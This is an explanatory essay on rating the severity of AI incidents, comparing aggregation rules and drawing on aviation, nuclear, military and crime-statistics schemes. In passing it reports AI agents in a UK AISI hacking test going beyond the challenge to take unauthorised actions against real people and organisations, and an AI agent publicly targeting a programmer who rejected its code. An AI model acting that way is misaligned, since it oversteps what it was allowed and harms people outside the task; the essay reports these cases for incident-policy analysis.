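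Asking more questions also takes more work. According to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database has been applied to every incident there. A language model can reduce this work, as one does for MIT's tracker, if its ratings are good enough.

Still, the reply is largely right about kinds of harm. A regulator doesn't need to decide whether the clinic's incident was "really" about privacy or about injury, and no information is lost if the form lets the clinic tick both. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies, which can coexist because they are used to answer different questions, from legal definitions, which eventually have to be reconciled if they conflict because they determine what people must do. A severity label used only for research is like a taxonomy, so researchers can keep the whole harm profile, but one that sets a reporting deadline is more like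 a legal definition. The clinic can't have both a two-day and a fifteen-day deadline, so somebody has to decide how to reduce its three levels of harm to one.

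## Putting different harms on one scale

The clinic's three levels of harm make up its harm profile. Suppose a regulator rates each kind of harm as 1 (negligible), 2 (minor), 3 (moderate), 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic), and lists the ratings in the order privacy harm, financial loss, physical injury. Incident A has the profile (3,3,3), so it did moderate harm of all three kinds. Incident B has the profile (4,1,1), so it did severe harm to privacy but negligible financial and physical harm. Which incident is worse?

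An incident with the profile (4,3,3) is worse than A, because it did more harm to privacy and no less harm of any other kind. But B did more harm to privacy than A and less financial and physical harm, so neither is worse until someone decides how to weigh these harms against each other.

Such pairs are common. Three harm types with five levels each give 125 possible profiles, and in 4,500 of the 7,750 pairs (58%), each profile is worse than the other on at least one harm type. With ten harm types, almost 99% of pairs conflict in this way. Real incidents should be easier to compare, because most of them probably cause negligible harm of most types, but a regulator would still face many pairs with no obvious order.

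### What each combining rule assumes

B is worse under the highest-category rule, which gives A a 3 and B a 4, but A is worse if the levels are added up, because its total is 9 and B's is 6.

The sum assumes that the steps between levels are equal, so that going from negligible to minor matters exactly as much as going from moderate to severe. Nothing in the words "minor" and "severe" supports this. Let wₖ be the weight of a harm at level k. Then A is worse than B only if

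3w₃ > w₄ + 2w₁.

If negligible harms have zero weight, A is worse than B only when a severe harm is less than three times as bad as a moderate one. A regulator who thinks a severe harm is five times as bad should rank B as worse.

If a weighted sum covers m harm types and gives each severity level more than m times the weight of the level below, no combination of lower-level harms can outweigh a single higher-level one. The weighted sum then ranks any two incidents with different highest levels in the same order as the highest-category rule.

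The highest-category rule doesn't need numerical weights, but it works only if the levels match across harm types. If the regulator had set the threshold for severe privacy harm a little higher, B would have been a 3 and tied with A. The rule also gives (4,4,4) and (4,1,1) the same label, although the first is clearly worse.

The sum distinguishes those two profiles, but it depends on how finely the regulator divides harm. If the regulator lists "identity theft" separately from "privacy", a leak that led to identity theft could count twice. The highest-category rule avoids this because two labels for the same harm don't raise the maximum.

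A compromise is to count several harms at one level as one harm at the next level up. In the FAA's table, for example, one or two serious injuries are Major but three are Hazardous. If three moderate harms of different kinds also counted as one severe harm, A would rise to 4 and tie with B. But the regulator would have to explain why the threshold is three and not two or ten.

### The clinic case under both rules

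To apply these rules to the clinic, somebody has to choose a level for each harm. One serious injury is Major in the FAA's table, the third of five categories, so the injury can be a 3. If the $300,000 fraud is a 2 and the leak of 40,000 records is a 3, the profile is (3,2,3), the highest level is 3 and the sum is 8.

By comparison, a delivery robot that kills a pedestrian and does no other harm has the profile (1,1,4), because one death is normally Hazardous in the FAA's table. Its highest level is 4 and its sum is 6. The highest-category rule ranks the death above the clinic incident, but the sum reverses that order, which many people would find hard to accept.

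Unequal steps between levels can reverse that result, even when the facts and the assigned levels stay the same. If levels 1 to 4 have weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, the clinic's total is 10 + 3 + 10 = 23 and the robot's is 1 + 1 + 50 = 52.

Under the highest-category rule, rating the leak a 4 instead of a 3 makes the whole clinic incident a 4, the same as the death. Any rating from 1 to 3 leaves the incident at 3, because the injury is already a 3.

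New facts also affect the results of the two rules differently. On the day of the leak, the profile is (3,1,1). It becomes (3,2,1) when the insurer finds the fraud and (3,2,3) when someone connects the injury with the leak. The sum rises from 5 to 6 to 8, while the highest level stays at 3. A stable label is convenient if it determines a deadline, but an official who sorts reports by that label would have no reason to look at the clinic's report again.

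The regulator would also have to turn the sum into a category by deciding where "moderate" ends and "severe" begins. With three harm types, the sum can be anything from 3 to 15. Adding another type would change that range, so the regulator would need to change the cut-offs too.

### Deaths, pollution and dollars in one table

The US Department of Defense has put unlike harms on one scale in its standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E (2012). Engineers use it to rate what a hazard in a weapon, vehicle or other system could do. A hazard qualifies for a category if it could cause any one of the results listed there:

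| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness with at least one lost work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
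| Negligible | Injury or illness with no lost work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The table ranks a death above a $9 million loss, and an $11 million loss above an injury that leaves one person partly disabled for life. It doesn't imply that a death is worth $10 million, because the top category has no upper limit, so it also includes a billion-dollar loss. People may disagree with the table's trade-offs, but they can see them, and an engineer doesn't have to invent new ones for each hazard.

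In the clinic case, the fraud would be Marginal. The injury would be Critical if it left the patient with a permanent partial disability, and probably Marginal otherwise, since one hospitalized person doesn't meet the threshold of three. There is no column for the leak's privacy harm, so it would count only if someone expressed it as one of the other harms, for example by estimating its cost in dollars.

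A regulator could add a privacy column with thresholds based on the number and sensitivity of the records. This would be easy to draft, but the regulator would have to decide how many leaked records belong in the same row as a death. Fixed dollar thresholds also make trends harder to track, because as prices rise, the same physical damage costs more and can move up a category.

### A scale that takes the highest of several ratings

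Nuclear regulators explicitly use the highest-category rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped develop the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, plus Level 0 for events with no safety significance. Chernobyl is Level 7, Three Mile Island is Level 5, and an event in which radiation kills one person is Level 4.

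Officials rate an event on up to three kinds of impact: on people and the environment, on the barriers that contain radiation at a facility, and on "defence in depth", the backup measures that prevent accidents or limit their effects. The highest of these ratings becomes the event's overall rating. If a reactor core melts but the building contains the radioactive material, the event can still get a high rating for the damaged barriers.

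The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. This makes the highest-category rule easier to defend. If the three ratings are comparable, three impacts at Level 3 add up to less than a third of one impact at Level 4, so ignoring the lower ratings loses little. A regulator who wants to use the highest-category rule for AI incidents could space the levels the same way.

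INES has an advantage that an AI scale would lack, because it covers only radiation. Officials can convert a release of any radioactive substance into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same effective dose. No such conversion exists between a leaked medical record and a wrong dose of a drug. The IAEA also excludes harms that would be hard to compare. If a worker at a nuclear plant dies of an electric shock, the death has no INES rating. The scale also excludes malicious acts, such as deliberately exposing people to radiation.

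Even within this narrow scope, the ratings depend on policy choices that seem sensible but don't follow from the physics of radiation. An event that weakens defence in depth without doing actual harm can't go above Level 3, however close it came to disaster. Officials can also raise the defence-in-depth rating by one level for problems such as a poor safety culture.

The IAEA describes INES as a tool for communicating with the public and warns against using it to compare the safety of countries, organisations or facilities. Countries report minor events differently, and the more serious events are too few for meaningful comparisons. An AI regulator who used severity labels to track trends would be going beyond the IAEA's intended use of INES.

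### Two scales kept apart

A regulator could also keep unlike harms on separate scales. EUROCONTROL's *Severity Classification Scheme for Safety Occurrences in ATM* (1999) has two scales for incidents in air traffic management (ATM). One covers the danger to aircraft and the people in them, from "no safety effect" to "accident". The other covers the ability to provide safe air traffic services, from "no effect" to "total inability".

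Suppose an air traffic control centre suddenly loses all its systems on a night with hardly any traffic. The failure could get the top rating on the scale for services and a low one on the scale for aircraft. Combining the two ratings would hide either how serious the failure was or that no aircraft came close to harm. Both scales also have a "not determined" category for cases with too little information or conflicting evidence.

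European air traffic specialists do combine the two kinds of effect when they predict hazards. *Guidance Material* puts a total inability to provide a safe service in the same severity class as an accident. This is reasonable because losing air traffic control matters for safety mainly as a possible cause of accidents, so both effects can be judged by the same outcome. But a loss of privacy is harmful even when it doesn't lead to injury. One of the clinic's patients was injured because of the leak, but the other 39,999 also lost control of their medical records.

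With separate scales, the clinic could report a 3 for privacy, a 2 for money and a 3 for injury without comparing the three harms. A regulator with different teams for privacy and patient safety could send each team the rating it needs. But one official who has to read all the reports would still have to decide how the clinic's incident compares with the robot's.

### What the FBI's hierarchy rule hid

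Crime statistics offer a rare chance to measure what is lost when each incident is recorded only under its highest category. For decades, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked American police forces to report only the most serious offence in an incident, with exceptions for arson and human trafficking. It ranked the other offences, from most to least serious, as murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (theft without force or a break-in) and motor vehicle theft. If someone robbed and then murdered a victim, the national figures left out the robbery.

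The FBI's newer system accepts up to ten offences per incident. To show the difference, the FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) applied the old rule to data from the new system. Of 6,572,870 incidents, 11.6% involved more than one offence. The effects on individual crimes were as follows:

| Offence | Reported in the new system | Lost under the hierarchy rule | Increase without the rule |
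|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 6,590 | 0 | 0% |
| Rape | 64,041 | 1,384 | 2.2% |
| Robbery | 92,934 | 569 | 0.6% |
| Aggravated assault | 337,793 | 4,000 | 1.2% |
| Larceny | 2,193,678 | 74,434 | 3.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 318,516 | 13,716 | 4.5% |

Burglary isn't in this table because the two systems count break-ins at storage facilities differently. For the other six offences, the rule left out 94,103 crimes, about 3% of the total. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found similarly small differences in an earlier comparison covering 1,131 police agencies from 1991 to 1996. Murder rates were the same, and rates of rape, robbery and aggravated assault were about 1% higher on average in the newer system.

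The FBI attributes the 1,384 missing rapes to incidents that also involved a murder. That would be about one rape for every five murders, which seems high, so some of the rapes may be missing for other reasons.

Losing 3% of offences would hardly matter for a rough national total, but it matters more for studying how crimes occur together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)* (2025), researchers could not use the old data to study incidents in which offenders committed several offences against the same victim. The rule probably dates from the limits of paper records, which wouldn't constrain an AI regulator designing an online form.

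The 3% figure can't be applied directly to AI incidents, because the loss depends on how often one incident involves several harms, and that is unknown for AI. The FBI's rule also discarded the offences themselves, whereas a severity label doesn't have to replace the rest of the report. If the clinic's form gives the incident a severity label of 3 and also records the leak, the fraud and the injury, someone counting privacy incidents can still find it.

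### A stress test with ten AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied it to ten cases. Their paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, provides the most direct evidence of what happens when a severity scale has no way to combine different harms.

The framework is a flowchart with eight criteria. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause of the incident and then whether the incident is in scope. The third criterion calls for immediate escalation in a few situations, such as when an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, even if no harm has happened yet. The fourth criterion groups incidents that share a root cause.

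For the fifth criterion, the assessor asks what kind of harm occurred and whether it reached Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic"). The last three criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible harm across borders, and near misses. An incident that reaches Level 4 and spreads across borders is escalated, which means it needs international coordination. A less serious incident may lead to an alert, so that countries can share information or offer support. The assessor discards all other incidents.

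Gomez and colleagues worked through each incident in the style of a tabletop exercise, asking whether the framework would have escalated it, at which step and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change. The outcomes for the original incidents were:

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
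| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Police disrupted an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement | Discard |
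| A military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| An AI company allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an identifiable role, such as the espionage. It worked less well for the sexualised images and the psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues report that both incidents scored Level 3 in several harm categories but did not reach Level 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine the scores. These incidents resemble incident A, which has a profile of (3,3,3).

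They also report that both incidents escalated. Once the assessors grouped many small cases into one cluster, each cluster passed the severity test, which requires Level 4. This appears to conflict with the statement that neither incident reached that level. One possible explanation is that the Level 3 scores came before grouping. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3, while millions of images together would reach 4 or 5.

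That explanation is incomplete. They also note that the main harms, including distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, didn't match the scale's descriptions. Grouping more cases doesn't fix this mismatch. The study gives no scores for the stages before and after grouping, so it isn't clear what raised the two incidents to Level 4.

Grouping combines many similar cases, so it doesn't solve the clinic's problem of combining three unlike harms in one case. If the clinic's profile is (3,2,3), it fails the severity test, and there are no other cases to group it with. The level assumed for its leak seems reasonable by the study's standards. Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm at Level 2 or 3 for an exposed database containing about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. But medical records are more sensitive than email addresses, so a 4 would also be defensible.

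Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might have made different judgements. They were also testing their own framework, without an independent list of incidents that should escalate. Part of their evidence that the images and the psychological harm were severe was that regulators had treated them as severe. The study can therefore show that a scale without a combining rule leaves a gap, but not how often that gap would occur in practice. They mainly recommend agreeing on harm categories and measurable severity levels before refining the escalation rules.

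### Can statistics supply the weights?

If the levels don't come with weights, a researcher can assign some. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents reported between 2014 and 2025. It used the same weights as the earlier clinic calculation: 1 for negligible, 3 for minor, 10 for substantial and 50 for severe. These weights give A a score of 30 and B a score of 52, so B is worse, whereas equal steps made A worse.

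Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether incidents were becoming more serious as well as more frequent. The monthly number of incidents showed almost no trend (p = 0.775). The weighted total rose slightly, but the evidence for the increase was weak (p = 0.078). They suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact.

The underlying ratings are too poor to support much of a conclusion. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor and three substantial, so 96% were in the two lowest categories. None was rated severe, although the data included a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and a pedestrian's death in a collision with an Uber test vehicle in 2018. Abraham and colleagues had used a field about the impact on national security as a substitute for severity, so a fatal crash could be rated minor.

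This mistake matters more than the exact weights. The 75 incidents have a total weight of 33 × 1 + 39 × 3 + 3 × 10 = 180. If the two fatal crashes had been rated severe, they would have added nearly 100 points and made up more than a third of the new total. Both happened in the first half of the period, so correcting their ratings would also have weakened the upward trend and might have reversed it. Abraham and colleagues recommend using an established injury scale, such as the one American police use for road crashes. That would help with vehicle incidents, but an injury scale doesn't cover privacy leaks.

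Giudici and colleagues tried to avoid arbitrary weights in their analysis of the MIT tracker. They point out that a scale from 0 to 5 ranks the levels but doesn't justify treating the gaps between them as equal. They calculated two kinds of score for each harm type, and the rankings were almost opposite. The first kind was calculated separately for each pathway, and for direct harm, malicious content came first (0.3588) and environmental harm last (0.2499). On the second kind, the indices of unevenness described earlier, environmental harm came first and malicious content last.

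The score for separate pathways turns out to assume equal steps after all. It is the area under a curve on which the six levels are evenly spaced, and this area works out as

(average level + 0.5) / 6.

If every incident were at level 1, the score would be 0.25, which is almost exactly the score for environmental harm. Moving one incident from level 1 to level 2 changes the score as much as moving it from level 4 to level 5, so ranking harm types by this score gives the same order as ranking them by average level.

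The indices of unevenness don't assume equal steps between severity levels, but only because they ignore the order of the levels. If every incident moved from level 1 to level 5, the indices would stay the same.

Neither kind of score would help the clinic, because both compare types of harm across many incidents rather than combining the harms within a single incident. A statistical method can show what follows from a set of weights, but the ratings alone aren't enough to determine how many leaked records are as bad as a broken leg.

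### The value judgements behind a common scale

Some people would object to any common scale because it hides a moral choice behind a number. A company that reads "severity 3" on the clinic's report can't tell that someone decided how a patient's injury compares with 40,000 people's loss of privacy. Gomez and colleagues concede that their own framework involves "implicit commensuration", meaning that it treats different kinds of harm as comparable without saying so.

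The choice also affects who gets attention. Deaths and property damage are easy to count, so they fit into thresholds. Gomez and colleagues warn that diffuse harms, and harms that fall mostly on marginalised groups, fit less well. The same act can also harm some people more than others. For example, a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. Gomez and colleagues suggest adjusting severity for vulnerable people, but they don't claim that this would make the scale neutral.

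The usual reply is that regulators can't avoid these judgements. An official with two hundred reports has to choose which to read first. An official who reads about the robot before the clinic has ranked a death above a leak, a fraud and an injury, even if the reports have no severity labels. A law that gives companies less time to report a death than a leak reflects a similar judgement. Without a common scale, the official's ranking may depend on mood or the day's headlines, and nobody outside the office can check it. Critics can at least dispute a published table like the Department of Defense's.

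This reply is convincing for triage, but less so for the other uses of a severity label. Deadlines depend on urgency as well as severity. A leak might need a faster report than an injury, because patients can still protect themselves from fraud. The regulator could set a deadline for each harm type and require the company to meet the earliest one that applies, without deciding which harm is worse. To track trends, the regulator could count privacy incidents and injuries separately.

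A common scale is therefore most useful where a rough ranking is enough. In those cases the regulator can tolerate some errors in the trade-offs, provided the form also keeps the harm profile. If the regulator later decides that privacy deserves more weight, it can recalculate the old labels from the stored profiles. The FBI could apply its old hierarchy rule to the detailed records from 2019, but it can't recover the missing offences from decades of reports that listed only the worst one.

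## What counts as one incident

Before filling in a harm profile, someone has to decide which harms belong to the incident. This decision can change the severity category even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### The clinic case as one report or 40,001

The clinic could treat everything that followed from the leak as one event. It could also file a separate report for each effect, or for each victim. The victims are the 40,000 patients and the insurer. Keep the levels assumed earlier (3 for the leak, 2 for the fraud and 3 for the injury), and let the exposure of one patient's record be a 1. The regulator would then receive these reports:

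| What one report covers | Reports | At level 3 | At level 2 | At level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain of events | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One effect | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One victim | 40,001 | 1 | 1 | 39,999 |

Every report in the table has exactly one category, so all three methods meet the requirement. But level 3 covers all of the reports in the first row, two thirds in the second and about one in 40,000 in the third. The leak also stops looking serious in the third row, because it was rated level 3 for the number of people it affected, and no single patient's report shows that number.

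One incident could also span many clinics. Suppose fifty clinics use the same AI agent, and the same flaw leaks 40,000 records from each. Each clinic knows about one leak and reports it as a 3. The agent's developer may see one flaw that exposed two million records, which might rate as a 4 or a 5. If the regulator adds the developer's report to the clinics' reports, it counts every record twice.

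Developers and deployers will often see different parts of an event. Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, the developer can see the dangerous event but not whether serious harm followed, while those who could assess the harm can't see the event. A developer and a deployer could therefore disagree about where an incident begins and ends without either making a mistake.

### Where an aviation event ends

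The FAA's "discrete effect" corresponds to the second row of the table, and the paraphrase's "occurrence" corresponds to the first.

Neither word determines where an occurrence ends. This is usually not a problem in aviation because a flight has a beginning and an end. Under the FAA's definition, an aircraft accident must happen between the time somebody boards intending to fly and the time everyone who boarded has got off.

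The clinic's incident has no equivalent of the moment when everyone gets off the plane. The FAA also has a broader definition of "accident", which includes a "series of events" that results in death, injury or damage. Under that definition, the leak, the fraud and the wrong dose might count as one accident. But the definition doesn't limit how long the series can last, or how many other people's decisions can come between the events.

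### Many small harms with one cause

Thousands of users made the sexualised Grok images without coordinating, and some of the images showed children. Gomez and colleagues, citing the research group AI Forensics, put the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. At that rate, users would make a million images in just over six days.

If each image is an incident, there are about 160,000 incidents a day at the peak rate, and Gomez and colleagues estimate that each has a severity of 2 or 3. If the whole episode is one incident, its severity is 4 or 5. A regulator could also count the people shown in the images or the users who made them, which would give different totals.

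The highest-category rule can't produce this rise in severity, because the highest category among a million incidents rated 3 is still 3. A regulator who groups the images into one incident needs a scale with thresholds for the number of people harmed, like the FAA's thresholds for injuries. As with the plane crash, splitting an episode then lowers the severity of each incident, and grouping raises it. A company that decides for itself what counts as one incident can choose whichever option makes its record look better.

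The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and cyberattacks at banks, insurers and similar firms, removes some of that choice. According to Gomez and colleagues, its detailed rules require a firm to combine related incidents with the same root cause. The thresholds for a serious incident include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in financial impact.

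For example, a bank with two million clients might have four short outages from one faulty software update, each affecting a different 30,000 clients. None of the outages reaches the client threshold on its own, but together they affect 120,000 clients. Without the rule, the bank could treat all four as minor.

A rule like this works only if people agree on the root cause. Each of the Grok images had at least two causes, a user's decision to make it and a product that allowed it. Grouping the images by user decision gives thousands of incidents, while grouping them by product gives one. Even more broadly, an analyst could trace almost every failure of a language model to the fact that its developer can't fully control it, and years of unrelated harm would become a single incident.

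Gomez and colleagues try to prevent this in their framework by recognising three kinds of shared cause (technical, capability and contextual) and setting time windows for each. These limits seem necessary, but they are somewhat arbitrary. Investigators may need months to find a cause, so four incidents in this year's statistics may later turn out to be one.

### How databases draw the line

People who maintain AI incident databases have had to decide what counts as one incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed three terms for the AI Incident Database. An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system was involved in harm or near harm. An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. A variant is an event that has the same causes and AI systems as an incident already in the database and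 involves similar harms.

Their example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The database had received at least nine reports about the systems, but its editors knew of no case in which one had misidentified someone. Under the proposal, these reports would describe an issue. The first known misidentification would be an incident, and each later one would be a variant of that incident.

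Variants were introduced mainly because editors could not write up thousands of near-identical events. They also avoid having to choose between splitting events into separate incidents and grouping them into one. Each event can have its own number, made up of the incident's number and a variant number, so a researcher can count either incidents or events.

The proposal has no method for rating severity. A rater could rate an incident with a million variants by its first event or by all the events together, and those ratings can be far apart, as with the Grok images. Grouping variants also doesn't help much with the clinic, because the leak, the fraud and the injury are different harms and so aren't variants of one another.

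The database's numbering doesn't always match other people's idea of an incident. The database has one number for the Grok images, but four for a group of Russian influence campaigns that Gomez and colleagues treated as one incident. One of those four records also appears under another of the ten incidents in their stress test, the disinformation planted in AI training data.

*Whose Risks Count?* has a more explicit procedure. Its 1,901 incidents come from a set of 9,001 that the researchers assembled from three public databases. They defined an incident as one harmful event or one continuous episode, including any later lawsuits, fines or recalls. A program joined records that shared a news article or a database number, then formed clusters of similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other. A language model then divided each cluster into incidents, and was instructed to treat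 repeated events of the same kind as separate incidents.

The researchers also instructed the model, "When unsure, keep records apart". They reasoned that a missed merger leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merger erases an incident. This makes sense for a study that counts incidents, but a regulator looking for accumulating harm has more reason to worry about a missed merger, because a severe pattern can stay hidden among reports that each look minor.

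If a newspaper reported the clinic injury six months after the leak, the 45-day window would keep the two records from starting in the same cluster, and the later checks might not join them. If they didn't, someone studying the data would see a privacy incident and an unrelated medical error.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) used yet another unit in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They collected 602 candidate records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents and merged duplicates, leaving 487. A whole campaign gets one record, however many victims or malicious files it involved, and so does a single vulnerability that nobody has exploited. Kumar and colleagues warn that their percentages describe records, not people affected, and a regulator's annual statistics would need the same warning.

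Each of these rules is defensible for its purpose, and a regulator could adopt any of them. The regulator could then compare its severity figures only with those of others who used the same rule.

### A condition with no beginning or end

Grouping assumes that there are separate events to group, but some AI systems harm many people a little every day, as air pollution does.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the two groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

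Gomez and colleagues give a figure of about 500,000 users for psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking combined. This seems to be a mistake, because OpenAI reported suicidal planning separately. OpenAI notes that some users are in more than one group, so the total should be between 1.2 million and 1.76 million.

For all of these figures, OpenAI counted users who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, not incidents. People had these symptoms long before chatbots existed, so the signs alone don't show that ChatGPT harmed the user. The weekly figures also can't be added up, because someone who shows signs of mania for ten weeks is counted ten times. Adding 560,000 for each week of a year gives about 29 million, which is not a count of people or incidents.

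Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning a continuing harm with no clear start, no end and no single event to isolate. Their flowchart doesn't work for such a harm because the harm is always crossing borders. The framework would either escalate it permanently, which would be uninformative, or never escalate it.

One proposal is to borrow a method from finance. Financial firms expect some losses from fraud and raise an alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For chatbots, the reportable event could be a jump above the usual level or a sustained increase. Either gives a regulator a dated event to classify rather than an ongoing condition.

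But a jump in the reported figure can come from a change in how it is measured. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that detecting such rare conversations produces false positives. Suppose the reported 0.07% consists of 0.05% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.02% whom the detector wrongly flags. If a new version of the detector doubles the false positives while users' health stays the same, the figure rises to 0.09%, an apparent increase of 160,000 people.

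A cruder alternative is to require one report per quarter, with one severity level for the whole quarter. Three months is arbitrary, but every company would use the same period, and a regulator could compare reports without deciding when the harm began. The companies would still need shared definitions. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI measures signs of psychosis and suicidal thinking while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", and the two overlap only partly.

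### A test that harmed nobody

The opposite problem arises when there is a clear event but no harm. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave AI agents a hacking challenge with internet access and without some of the usual safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the agents went beyond the challenge and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

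AISI treated this as one incident, although it could have counted it differently. It ran the challenge 122 times, agents overstepped in 10 runs, and staff catalogued 19 actions. AISI says the 19 actions were "not separate incidents" because they clustered into a few connected behaviours.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which the company's model took unsanctioned actions, and the tenth involved an OpenAI model. If each company had reported on its own model, a regulator would have received two reports of what AISI considers one incident.

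The severity is harder to settle than the count. On a scale of actual harm, the incident belongs in or near the lowest category, along with a chatbot that gets a recipe wrong. Yet AISI called it serious from the start, and did so again in an October follow-up (AISI, 2026) while repeating that it had caused no real-world harm.

Part of the reason is what could have happened. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. But AISI also stressed that the behaviour was new and that nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Even a perfect estimate of the potential harm would leave out these points, because they concern what the models are inclined to do. A regulator who wants to know about such conduct should probably ask about it separately instead of raising the severity level to signal concern.

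### The accident that could have happened

Aviation authorities have long rated events by what they could have become. *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, from the Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL, defines the most severe class of incident as one in which an accident nearly occurred. According to a note in it, an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". The same mistakes may lead two aircraft to collide or to miss each other by ten metres.

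The AAIA, Hong Kong's air accident investigation authority, uses a two-part test based on ICAO's rules. Investigators ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident, and then what defences remained to prevent one. They count only defences that worked and any still in reserve. If an accident was credible and few or no defences remained, the event is a serious incident. Otherwise it is an ordinary incident.

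By that test, the AISI case looks like a serious incident, at least if real harm was a credible outcome. The defences that worked relied mostly on people being careful, and AISI doubted that this would reliably stop a more capable agent.

*The common European risk classification scheme*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, turns the same idea into a score. The analyst first identifies the most likely type of accident the event could have become and how many people that accident could have killed. Together these determine a letter, from E for an accident with only injuries or minor damage to X for one with more than 100 possible deaths. An event that could not have led to an accident gets an A.

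The analyst then works out how close the event came to being an accident. The scheme lists eight barriers in order, from aircraft design to last-moment protections and luck, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The analyst finds the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of the relevant barriers still behind it. A table converts the sum into a number from 0 to 9, where 0 means the accident happened.

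If two airliners with 150 seats each are on course to collide, the letter is X. If a warning system (weight 3) turns them away while a late recovery (weight 1) and the final protections (weight 1) are still in reserve, the sum is 5 and the score is X3. If the warning fails and the pilots swerve at the last second, the sum is at most 2 and the score is X1. If the planes collide, the score is X0.

Each score also has a numerical value, so that analysts can add up many events:

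| Event | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners collide | X0 | 1,000,000 |
| Pilots swerve at the last second | X1 | 100,000 |
| An accident that could have killed only one person, and did | I0 | 10,000 |
| Warning system turns the airliners away | X3 | 1,000 |

The near collision in which nobody was hurt counts ten times as much as the death. This weighting is reasonable for preventing future disasters, but it would be a poor way to measure how much harm aviation did last year.

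EASA's scheme gives almost every event exactly one score, but it has the same kind of gap as the FAA's table. For aircraft that run off a runway, the highest row covers 20 to 100 possible deaths, so no row covers a 150-seat airliner. Analysts presumably use the highest row.

The scheme would be harder to apply to AI. An aircraft has a known number of seats, which limits how many people aboard can die, and investigators have studied enough accidents to know which outcomes are likely. A leaked medical record could lead to nothing, to fraud or to a fatal dose, and a piece of malicious code could reach ten computers or ten million. Analysts who rated every AI incident by the worst outcome they could imagine would put most in the top category. Hong Kong's investigators avoid this by rating incidents by the most credible outcome, but people can disagree much more about what is credible for AI than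 for a near collision.

### One severity or two?

A regulator has to decide what to do with near misses, and each option has a drawback. It can leave them out, as *Whose Risks Count?* did when it dropped news events in which no harm had occurred. The counts then describe real harm, but the regulator learns about a danger only after somebody gets hurt.

A classification scheme can include near misses and rate them by actual harm, but almost all of them would then be in the lowest category. Of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, 303 involved no actual harm, and most of these were security flaws that researchers had found and reported. Rating by actual harm could not separate the most dangerous of these flaws from the most trivial.

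Or the regulator can rate everything by potential harm. Near misses then get the attention they deserve, but a rising number of "catastrophic" incidents might mean only that companies are reporting more near misses. EASA's scheme partly avoids this by recording how close each event came to being an accident, but its score doesn't show how many people the event actually killed or injured.

It therefore seems better to give an incident two severity values, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could credibly have followed. Gomez and colleagues do something similar for the exposed database in their stress test, rating it 2 or 3 for actual harm and 4 or 5 for what could have happened if criminals had found it. This still meets the requirement, because the incident has exactly one category on each scale.

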